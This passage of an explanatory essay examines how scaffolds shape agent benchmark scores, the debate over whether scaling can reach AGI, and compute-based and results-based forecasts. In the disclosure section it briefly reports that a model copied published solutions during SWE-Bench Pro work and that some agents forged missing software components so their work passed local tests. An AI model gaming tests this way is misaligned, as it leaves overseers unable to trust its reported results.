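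OpenAI had already complained about the test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning and cut off old text. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning and summaries, so in its view the test removed functions the model normally has. In one game where no leading model had solved any level beyond the first, Sol solved all six levels with both functions enabled.

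After Astra's launch, OpenAI concluded that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize treated 62.7% as Astra's score for comparison with other developers' models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. It was still impressed that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Astra's 99.9% score indicates what it can do with the memory it normally has. That score can't be used to rank Astra against a model that had to rely on notes, but many news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledged that it had done so too. On the Standard harness, where the two models can be compared, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

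As with other joint gains, each change's share of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% depends on which comes first. If the model changes first, it contributes 55 points and the scaffold 37. In OpenAI's own test, the company's two settings tripled Sol's score. If they also tripled the 7.8%, Sol would reach about 23%. In that case, changing the scaffold first would credit it with about 16 points and the better model with 77.

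The vendor Strands Agents has reported an even larger effect for Anthropic's Opus 5. It says the model scored 99.95% with the company's scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. That claim needs independent confirmation, because a team that tunes a scaffold on games it can see may score much higher on them than on hidden ones.

### A moving boundary

OpenAI's complaint points to a difficulty in treating the scaffold as a separate way to improve performance. Developers now train models inside scaffolds, so the models learn to depend on particular tools and a particular kind of memory. If an evaluator takes those away, a model's score falls partly because the model has lost the setting in which its training was useful.

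Models also take over functions that the scaffold used to perform. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, users had to request step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. Models now learn to do this unprompted through reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe the same shift for planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors. When a developer trains a model to do something the scaffold used to do, the gain comes from training instead of the scaffold, even if the user notices no difference.

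Zhang, Xu and colleagues doubt that better models will make scaffolds unimportant. They note that as its models improved, Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. They also cite a method that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% by automatically rewriting the scaffold. In their view, no model can make up for a scaffold that gives it no feedback. That is probably right, but mini-swe-agent's results show that the feedback can be as simple as the output of a command.

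Joint training might give a developer's own scaffold an advantage. GPT-5.4's poor result with CORE-Agent fits this idea, but Opus 4.6 is a counterexample. It solved 92.3% of the CORE-Bench tasks with Anthropic's Claude Code and all of them with CORE-Agent. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 58.0% with Claude Code, the lowest score of any scaffold in the survey.

### What a fair comparison must disclose

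An agent's score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Readers can attribute the score to the model only if they know what the scaffold did, including which decisions it handled in the model's place.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from the team's own test, in which a model had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also rewarded well-formed records even if they were invented. The team needed two changes to fix the test. They left the decisions to the models and checked the records against the right answers, and the scores of eight models then ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

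| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scaffold, version and tools | The same model can gain or lose more than 40 points on CORE-Bench |
| Decisions the scaffold makes itself | The score may measure the software instead of the model |
| What the model can remember | This separated Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| Reasoning setting, time limit, and tokens read and written | A better score may come from more inference compute |
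| Network access and method of grading | The agent may find the answer or interfere with the test |
| Number of tasks and runs | Small differences may be chance |

Network access can inflate results considerably. While preparing SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site hosting the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They also found that some agents forged missing software components, so their solutions passed the tests in the agent's own workspace but failed in a clean copy.

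Evaluators can use one scaffold for every model, which makes the comparison consistent but may favour some models over others, or they can test each model with several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two scaffolds, with everything else held fixed. This shows whether the better model stays ahead when the scaffold changes, provided there are enough tasks and repeated runs to distinguish a real reversal from chance.

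## Same paradigm or a new one

Whether "scaling up" can produce human-level AI depends on which improvements count as scaling. In the best-known poll on the question, published in a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The report's chapter on AGI describes this result as doubt about "current machine learning paradigms". Neither phrase specifies which improvements count as scaling up or which methods count as current.

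News outlets interpreted "scaling up" in different ways. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the researchers doubted the scaling up of large language models. TechSpot described scaling up as "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". Futurism's *Tip the Scales* kept "scaling up" in quotation marks but explained it as more hardware. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* named language models in the headline and "existing AI systems" in the text. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, used another meaning when she spoke to Brodsky in *Beyond big models*. She wanted researchers integrating different approaches, "not just making models bigger".

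One of these claims can be true while another is false. Letting a model reason for longer uses more computing power, so TechSpot's wording seems to cover it, but TechSpot presents it as an alternative to scaling. Someone who doubts language models might still expect a great deal from a much larger network trained on video.

The 76% also represents fewer people than the coverage implied. Live Science and TechSpot applied the percentage to all 475 people in the survey, but respondents could choose which themes to answer questions on. About 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 people. Live Science made the same mistake when it reported that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI don't match reality. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter with that result,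 warns that its respondents were self-selected. They made up only 36% of the people surveyed, so the 79% represents about 135 people.

About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, where developers build the largest models. "Unlikely" has no fixed probability, so a respondent who chose it might still have put the chance at one in five. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' answers to surveys about AGI change substantially with the framing of the question.

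Another result suggests that respondents did not share one idea of "current approaches". According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), 84% thought that neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Anyone who believes that and regards current approaches as purely neural should also doubt that scaling them up will work, but the share who doubted scaling was eight points lower. Some respondents may have thought that current systems already include other components, such as search and ordinary software. The gap could also exist because different people answered the two questions or because some respondents were unsure.

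The survey shows that many researchers were sceptical in early 2025, but it can't establish which additions to the methods of that time would have changed their minds.

### Four tests for "more of the same"

In this debate, a paradigm is the set of methods a speaker holds fixed when saying that progress came from more of the same. Four tests are in common use, though people seldom state them:

- By the money test, an improvement is more of the same if a developer could have bought it without a new idea. Ord draws the line here. For him, scaling is "just adding more GPUs", and he contrasts it with progress from "just adding more AI researchers".
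- By the objective test, it is more of the same if developers still train the model towards the same goal, such as predicting the next token.
- By the architecture test, it is more of the same if the network keeps the same basic design.
- By the prediction test, it is more of the same if someone could have forecast it from a curve fitted to earlier models.

A larger pre-training run with an unchanged recipe and more text of the same kind passes all four tests. The table applies the tests to five changes that developers have made and one that many researchers want. The last is continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills from its own experience after release.

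| Change | Could money alone buy it? | Same objective? | Same architecture? | Predictable from the earlier curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | No | Yes | No | No, the slope changed |
| Chinchilla rule | No, it was a finding about how to spend the same compute | Yes | Yes | No, the earlier fit favoured a different split |
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Yes, apart from small additions | Partly, since only some parts of the network process each token | No, it needs a new fit |
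| Reasoning models | Not at first, but later growth could be bought | No, the model earns rewards for right answers | Yes | No, they have curves of their own |
| Tool use | Partly, since engineers must build the scaffold | Yes, unless the model also practises with the tools | Yes for the model, no for the whole system | No |
| Continual learning | Not with any established method | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | No |

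The objective and architecture tests lead to opposite conclusions in the two most important cases. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers changed the architecture but not the objective, so it was a new paradigm only by the architecture test. Reasoning models were a new paradigm only by the objective test, since they changed the objective but kept the architecture. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, for instance, has the same architecture as the base model it came from.

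The money and prediction tests are so strict that almost every advance fails them when it first appears. Even the Chinchilla rule fails, although it changed only the ratio of model size to training text. By this standard, the field has entered a new paradigm every year or two since 2017, and "AGI needs a new paradigm" would be a much weaker claim than it sounds, because developers could meet that need by making discoveries at their usual rate.

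Both tests also classify the same method differently at different times. In 2024, o1-style reasoning was a new idea, because nobody could have produced it by enlarging GPT-4's pre-training run. It became ordinary scaling soon afterwards, once OpenAI had shown that the method worked and a rival could use more chips on it and fit a curve to the results.

The money test is also ambiguous about what the money is spent on. A developer can pay experts to write thousands of new practice tasks without any new idea about training. This counts as scaling if "money alone" includes buying data, but not if it means only adding GPUs.

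Continual learning is hard to classify because several different methods might provide it. A developer could give the model a text window long enough to hold months of its own work. This would pass the objective and architecture tests, though it might be expensive. A scaffold could keep notes and retrieve them later, which would leave the model unchanged. Or the software could keep adjusting the parameters during use, which would require a way to learn from a few experiences without damaging older skills. The Decoder lists the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings that the AAAI researchers found in current systems. Whether overcoming it would take a new paradigm depends on which method works.

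### What the defenders of scaling hold fixed

The essay people cite most often in favour of scaling is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. It draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while. General methods that could use more computing later overtook the systems that relied on this knowledge. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

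The essay gives advice about which kinds of methods to develop. It does not predict that any particular method will reach human-level intelligence, and it leaves plenty of room for new methods. A better learning algorithm that made good use of more compute would fit the lesson but still fail all four tests.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel paraphrases Sutton as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would need neither billions of dollars' worth of data and compute nor specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Patel adds that he is not sure Sutton would put it that way. On this view, a developer can follow the bitter lesson in spirit and still put its compute into the wrong method.

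The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a more specific claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have found an architecture that scales well, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with the training tasks. In the weak form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one. The strong form applies only after researchers have found the architecture, so it is compatible with the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but a long series of further necessary inventions would count against it.

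Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had drawn a wider boundary four years earlier. *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016) calls an AGI "prosaic" if developers can build it without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano thought it plausible that a large neural network, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, could reach human level through some form of reinforcement learning. He argued that safety researchers did not need to wait for a theory of intelligence before studying such a system.

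All five past changes in the table are arguably prosaic, since none of them explained how intelligence works. Christiano's boundary therefore allows a lot of invention. It also depends on judging which ideas are fundamental, and researchers could easily disagree about whether the Transformer is one.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that he still holds the hypothesis he set out in a 2017 document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever techniques matter much less than a short list of factors, which he restated to Patel:

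1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as next-token prediction or reward for reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the calculation numerically stable

Reinforcement learning is on the list under the fifth factor, and Amodei calls its scaling "just the same" as that of pre-training. He points to charts from other companies showing that maths contest scores rise with the logarithm of training, and says Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. Patel objected that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, but Khatri and colleagues had published one the year before, for much smaller models than Anthropic's.

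Amodei's list of factors leaves out architecture. That is a serious omission if Gundlach's team is right that most of the efficiency gain it reconstructed came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Amodei could count the switch under the last two factors, because he says their purpose is to let compute flow smoothly through the network. But then any design that trains better would fit the hypothesis, so the hypothesis would rule out very little.

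Amodei conceded that it remains a puzzle that models learn from trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters. He tentatively suggested that pre-training falls somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a network starts from random numbers while a brain starts with inherited structure. Learning from a long text within a single session would then fall between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel asked why developers pay for so many practice environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is to make the models generalise, and compared it with the move from GPT-1, which trained on a narrow collection of fiction, to GPT-2, which trained on a broad sample of the web.

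### What the sceptics think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, helped create the GPT models and now runs Safe Superintelligence, disputes this point about generalisation. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Pre-training had given companies a reliable way to turn more compute and data into better results, which made it a safer investment than research. But the data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times the scale would transform what models can do. He therefore expected another age of research, this time with very large computers.

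Sutskever was reluctant to call the growth of reinforcement learning "scaling". He compared today's models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may have a less successful career than a more talented student who practised for 100 hours. After the interview, he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

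Amodei and Sutskever disagree about the facts as well as the vocabulary. Amodei expects broader practice to produce broad ability, while Sutskever thinks models generalise far worse than people for a reason that more practice won't remove. Cheng and colleagues found that maths practice had mixed effects on other tasks, which gives each view some support. But their training runs were small and covered few subjects, so the results do not rule out Amodei's expectation for much broader training.

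François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at familiar tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A model that has seen a million similar problems can be very skilled at them and still learn slowly. He argued for years that larger language models mostly became better at retrieving and recombining patterns from their training.

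Chollet looked instead to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes how it approaches a problem while working on it. The system might train briefly on the examples it is given or search through possible solutions. When o3 did well on his puzzles in December 2024, he revised his view of what leading models could do. He called the result a real advance in adapting to new tasks and attributed it to a new method, after scaled-up pre-training had failed his test. He said that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced it, and that o3 was still not AGI.

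Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols, as algebra and ordinary programs do. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) sets out this proposal, and *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) adds that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding. In 2025, he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated him, because they did better when they could write and run programs.

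Many AAAI respondents seem to share his preference. In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% of those who answered estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. That estimate is hard to apply to a language model that runs Python. The model supplies the idea and writes the program, but the computer runs the program by exact rules. People could describe this system as either mostly neural or half symbolic.

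Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects mainly to the training objective. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that learns a model of the world, largely from observation, and uses it to plan. The system would predict abstract features of what happens next, because many details of a video are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company pursuing this approach. His proposal fails the objective test, but it could pass the architecture test, because researchers have already built early versions with Transformers.

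The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that the problem is training "large feedforward circuits". Such a circuit passes information in one direction through a fixed number of steps. Russell argues that it must be enormous to represent some concepts, and even then it represents them with gaps, which is why ordinary players can beat Go programs that were supposed to be superhuman. Reasoning models weaken part of this argument. A model that writes 10,000 tokens and reads them back runs its circuit 10,000 times, so the number of steps is no longer fixed. But these models still store what they have learned in the same kind of circuit, so Russell's point about representation may still hold.

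These critics agree that enlarging language models will not be enough, but Marcus wants explicit symbols, LeCun wants learned models of the world, and Sutskever has not disclosed what he is working on. All of them could have belonged to the 76% without agreeing on an alternative.

### "Scaling will not reach AGI", step by step

The sceptical argument usually has three premises and a conclusion, and how plausible each is depends on what "scaling" means. In the narrow sense, it means larger pre-training runs with the same architecture and more text. In the broad sense, it means more compute and data of every kind, plus any methods that let developers use them.

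| Step | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| AGI needs a certain ability, such as learning new skills from little experience | Depends on the definition of AGI | Depends on the definition of AGI |
| Current systems lack it | Fairly easy to defend for base models | Disputed for systems that reason, use tools and keep notes |
| Scaling will not supply it | Plausible, though no scaling law proves it | Requires a claim about methods that nobody has invented yet |
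| So scaling will not reach AGI | May well be true, but few developers are trying it | Hard to show either true or false |

The definitions behind the first premise vary even in the news coverage. Live Science described AGI as a system that learns at least as effectively as people do. TechSpot described it as one that matches or surpasses human cognition. A system that performed every office job well after training on trillions of tokens might meet TechSpot's definition but not Live Science's. Chollet's objection concerns how efficiently a system learns, so it is strongest under Live Science's definition. An employer deciding whether to buy the system might care only about TechSpot's.

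The second premise is easier to accept on the narrow reading, which covers only base models, than on the broad reading, which covers the best complete systems, where the evidence changes quickly. The 2025 Live Science article cited benchmark scores that were levelling off and the fact that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and the later GPT-5.3 Codex scored far higher than GPT-5 on Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold.

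Scaling laws are less help in judging the third premise than either side tends to assume. They predict loss, not abilities, so they can't show that a gap is permanent or that scaling will produce AGI. The narrow premise rests on other evidence, such as the large difference between base models and post-trained ones on hard maths problems. This evidence makes it reasonable to doubt that pre-training alone would be enough, but it doesn't settle the question, since nobody has tried with a thousand times more compute.

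Pre-training alone may be unable to reach AGI, but as of 2026 all the leading developers combine it with reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools. Proving that pre-training alone is insufficient would therefore not require any of them to change course.

On the broad reading, the conclusion is a strong claim but almost impossible to test. If a developer announces an AGI, the system will almost certainly have used a great deal of compute and data, so a defender of scaling can claim it as a success. It will probably also contain a method that did not exist in 2025, so a sceptic can argue that scaling alone was not enough. If no AGI appears, the sceptic can claim to have been right, while the defender can ask for more compute. "Scaling will reach AGI" is also hard to test on the broad reading, because it excludes almost no route to success.

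To settle the disagreement, people could agree in advance on the date, the methods and the goal. They could ask, for example, whether any system built only with methods published by March 2025, but with unlimited compute and data, could do the work of a newly hired software engineer for a year. This would still be hard to answer clearly, because leading developers keep their methods secret and outsiders cannot tell how much of an improvement came from new ideas.

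### Has either side moved the boundary?

Sceptics accuse defenders of scaling of changing their thesis to fit events. For several years, the evidence for scaling consisted of pre-training curves, and the plan was to train larger models. After the disappointment over GPT-4.5, many of the same defenders pointed to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning and called those scaling too.

The best reply is that the broader thesis predates the disappointment. Christiano's 2016 essay already combined large networks with memory and reinforcement learning. Amodei says his document was never specifically about language models and drew on systems that learned to play games through reinforcement learning. He also says his expectations could fail if models master tasks that a program can check, such as coding, but never generalise fully to those it can't, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing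 a novel.

This reply works for Christiano, whose essay anyone can read. It is weaker for Amodei, who was recalling the list nearly a decade later. He told Patel "I think I listed seven", and he dated the document to 2017 but also to just after the release of GPT-1, which was in 2018. And Sutskever, who was at OpenAI when it adopted the strategy, uses the narrower meaning.

The broad thesis also has less evidence than its defenders sometimes suggest. The regular curves from 2020 and 2022 describe pre-training loss. They don't directly support a forecast that depends on reinforcement learning, whose curves are newer, cover a smaller range and have a ceiling. Anyone who widens the thesis needs separate evidence for each lever they add.

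Defenders of scaling make the opposite accusation. They say critics declare a task impossible for language models, then stop calling a system a language model once it succeeds at the task. Chollet treated o3 as a break with earlier models, and Marcus counted a language model that runs Python as a hybrid.

Both men can answer that they named the missing component beforehand. Marcus called for hybrid systems in 2020, well before chatbots could run code. Chollet argued before o3 that progress on his puzzles would come from combining neural networks with a search for solutions. If a critic says a system needs a certain component, and the system succeeds after developers add something similar, the critic deserves some credit.

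How much credit critics of scaling deserve depends on how closely the added components resemble the ones they proposed. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning, guided by an evaluator, but OpenAI described its reasoning models as language models trained with reinforcement learning. In 2020, Marcus called for large stores of explicit knowledge and built-in models of how the world works. A Python interpreter provides neither, and the model writes the programs itself, a skill it learned mostly from text. These systems vindicate Marcus only partly at most, and a defender of scaling could cite them as evidence that a large network learns to use symbols when it has access to them.

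Specific predictions of failure are the best test of a sceptic's view. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that no model trained only on text, however large, would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. Language models were soon describing this correctly. A defender of LeCun can reply that a correct answer in words does not show the understanding a robot would need to clear the table. That may be true, but it is a claim that requires a robot to test, and it differs from the one he made in 2022.

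## What forecasts and legal thresholds count as scale

Forecasters who want a date and legislators who want a rule need a number, so they have to decide what to count as scale. Some forecasters extrapolate inputs, projecting how much compute developers will have and how much more they will get out of it with better methods. Others extrapolate results, such as test scores or the length of the tasks that models can finish, without first settling what causes them. Laws mostly count inputs, because developers can add them up before anyone tests the model.

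### Three forecasts built from inputs

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, this involves estimating how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for that much compute.

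Cotra answered the first question by analogy with the human brain. Her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model does in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. H is the length of each example, or roughly how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. Cotra thought any value of H from one second to several years was plausible, so her median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

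For the second question, she projected that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050. The forecast has no separate term for post-training. Cotra expected developers to fine-tune models and train them on human preferences, but she treated this as part of the training run.

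Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*. He projected that compute and algorithms would each add about half an order of magnitude a year, or four in total over four years. His best guess for the period from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 was closer to five, with a range of three to six, partly because he thought an especially large computing cluster was plausible.

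Aschenbrenner divides algorithmic progress into two kinds. "Within-paradigm" improvements produce a better base model from the same compute, and he includes them in his total. "Unhobbling" lets a model use abilities it already has, through preference training, step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds and longer context windows. He leaves it out of the total because it is hard to express in the same unit, though he thinks the gains are at least roughly similar in size. He cites a set of agent tasks on which GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the base model to nearly 40% with better post-training, tools and scaffolding. Some commentators have since added unhobbling to his total as a third half-order of magnitude a year.

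MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combine training compute, better algorithms and post-training in one unit. They estimate that training compute grows 4.5× a year and that better algorithms contribute another 3×. Post-training contributes a further 3×, a figure they take from an informal estimate by Anthropic. Multiplied together, the three give growth of more than 30× a year. They also count the growing stock of chips that run finished models, at about 2.5× a year, because they want to know how much research all AI systems could do together.

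| Forecast | Compute | Algorithms | Post-training | Growth over four years at these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Spending and price of compute | Required compute halves every 2 to 3 years | No separate term | About 170× |
| Situational Awareness | 0.5 OOM a year | 0.5 OOM a year | Large, but outside the sum | 10,000× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 4.5× a year | 3× a year | 3× a year | About 33,000× without post-training, 2.7 million× with it |

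The first row uses a figure from Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which puts Cotra's expected growth in effective compute at 3.6× a year. The observed figure was 10.7×. Over six years, that gap compounds to a factor of nearly 700. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she expected to be about 30% a year and later estimates put at 200%. She had written that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 revision of Cotra's model, the revision's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

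Historical estimates like the 200% are very uncertain, and they count gains from better data as algorithmic progress. Byrnes's estimate for the core learning methods alone is about 30% a year, the same as Cotra's figure. If he is right, her estimate was reasonable for learning methods, and her forecast went wrong because it had no term for data.

### Four years of growth, multiplied

An example with round rates close to those of MacAskill and Moorhouse shows how much the choice of terms matters. In this example, compute grows 5× a year and the other two terms grow 3× each.

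| What the forecast counts | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5× | 625× |
| Compute and algorithms | 15× | About 50,000× |
| Compute, algorithms and post-training | 45× | About 4 million× |

Three forecasters who agree on every trend could give estimates of how much AI will "scale up" in four years that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. All three estimates would be correct, but it would be a mistake to compare one forecaster's total with another's threshold.

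The same mistake can happen within one forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 had at most a million times the effective compute of GPT-2, and that another leap of that size would take just over four years at 30× a year. But the 30× includes post-training and the million does not. With post-training, they put the gap closer to ten million, which would take 4.7 years at 30× a year. Leaving post-training out of both figures lowers the growth rate to 13.5× a year, so a millionfold leap would take 5.3 years. Either correction adds only a year or so.

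### What the sum counts twice

Multiplying the three rates assumes that no improvement is counted in more than one of them. That assumption is doubtful in at least three places.

Rates of algorithmic progress based on benchmark scores already include gains from post-training. Anson Ho's personal estimate of 10× a year includes these gains, so multiplying it by another 3× for post-training would count them twice. The 3× that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for algorithms comes from a study of pre-training loss, which avoids most of this problem. Some overlap remains because they list synthetic data as a post-training improvement, and training a base model on synthetic text also lowers its loss.

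Compute and post-training overlap when the compute figure covers the whole training run. If a developer doubles total training compute by adding as much reinforcement learning as pre-training, the doubling goes into the first term. If the forecaster then enters the model's improvement after reinforcement learning as the third term, the sum counts reinforcement learning twice, once as compute and once as the improvement it produced.

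The largest overlap is probably with inference compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that many post-training improvements work by making better use of extra compute per answer. A gain of 3× a year compounds to 81× over four years. Under Ord's rule of thumb, longer answers alone could produce that gain if each used about 530 times as much compute. The stock of chips for running models would grow about 39-fold over the same period, at 2.5× a year, so developers could serve fewer answers than before unless each token took much less compute to produce.

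MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that "AI research effort" grows 25× a year without post-training and 75× with it. The 25× figure assumes that new chips run more copies of a model and that each copy uses no more compute than before. The 75× figure adds improvements that partly depend on each copy using more compute. The same compute can't both run more copies and give each copy more, so the true multiplier should be below 75×, although nobody has measured how far below.

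A rough correction to the four-year sum is to assume that half of the post-training term, measured in orders of magnitude, is already counted elsewhere. The term would then contribute 9× instead of 81×, and the total would fall from about 4 million to about 460,000. That is still an enormous increase, so double counting doesn't refute the claim that AI inputs are growing fast, but the last factor of ten in such a forecast deserves little confidence.

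### If compute growth slows

Compute cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow by roughly another 10,000× before they reach limits such as the supply of power, probably within a decade. The effect of a slowdown on the sum depends on whether algorithmic progress can continue without growth in compute.

In their moderate scenario, every tenfold increase in compute brings a 5.4-fold gain from algorithms. This keeps the historical relationship between growth in compute (4.5× a year) and gains from algorithms (3× a year). With the round rates above, the same method gives a gain of about 4.8-fold. The table shows what happens if growth in compute drops from 5× to 2× a year.

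| Assumption over four years | Compute | Algorithms | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 5× a year | 625× | 81× | About 50,000× |
| Compute grows 2× a year, algorithms continue at 3× | 16× | 81× | About 1,300× |
| Compute grows 2× a year, algorithms slow in proportion | 16× | 6.6× | About 106× |

The last two rows differ by a factor of twelve, and we can't tell from the historical record which is closer to the truth, because compute and algorithms grew together. There is reason to expect some slowdown, since researchers need compute to test ideas. Also, if some gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, part of the measured 3× came from using known methods at larger scale and would stop once budgets stopped growing.

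The main reason to expect algorithms to keep improving is that people, and perhaps AI systems, can find better methods without larger training runs. MacAskill and Moorhouse's later scenario covers the decade after AI matches human researchers. In its conservative version, they assume no growth in training compute but still project a gain of 2.5× a year from algorithms. If algorithmic progress depended strictly on growth in training compute, that gain would be zero. They therefore rely on one view of algorithmic progress before AI can do research and another afterwards. This change may be justified, but the forecast depends on it far more than on the exact growth rate of compute.

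They also warn that the inputs complement each other, so nobody can simply extrapolate one input's effect over many orders of magnitude. A millionfold gain in effective compute that came almost entirely from algorithms might have a different effect from one that came mostly from chips.

### Forecasts built from results

A forecaster can avoid these problems by extrapolating what models achieve. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gives the same tasks to a model. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success on a task to the time people take to complete it. The time horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.

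| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (released March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones, so the most recent part of the trend is the least certain.

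A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace a person for two working days. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks of about half an hour. The tasks used to measure horizons also have clear goals and a way to score the result, which much office work lacks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, covers more kinds of ability. It builds on the common scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model can have a score even if it has been tested on only some of the benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year.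 From GPT-5 to Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, so the faster trend has continued.

Points on the index have no natural meaning outside it, unlike hours of human work, but the index draws on many benchmarks and so depends less on one collection of tasks. Neither measure separates the effects of pre-training, data, reinforcement learning, inference compute and the evaluator's scaffold. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, a larger token budget alone lengthened the time horizon about sevenfold.

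Very different causes can fit the same steady trend in results equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every four months while compute grew 5× a year and algorithms and post-training each improved 3× a year. Growth in compute then slows to 2× a year, and the other two continue as before. If each factor contributed in proportion to its growth rate, the doubling time lengthens to about 5.3 months. If compute alone drove the trend, it lengthens to about 9.3 months.

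### From a trend to a date

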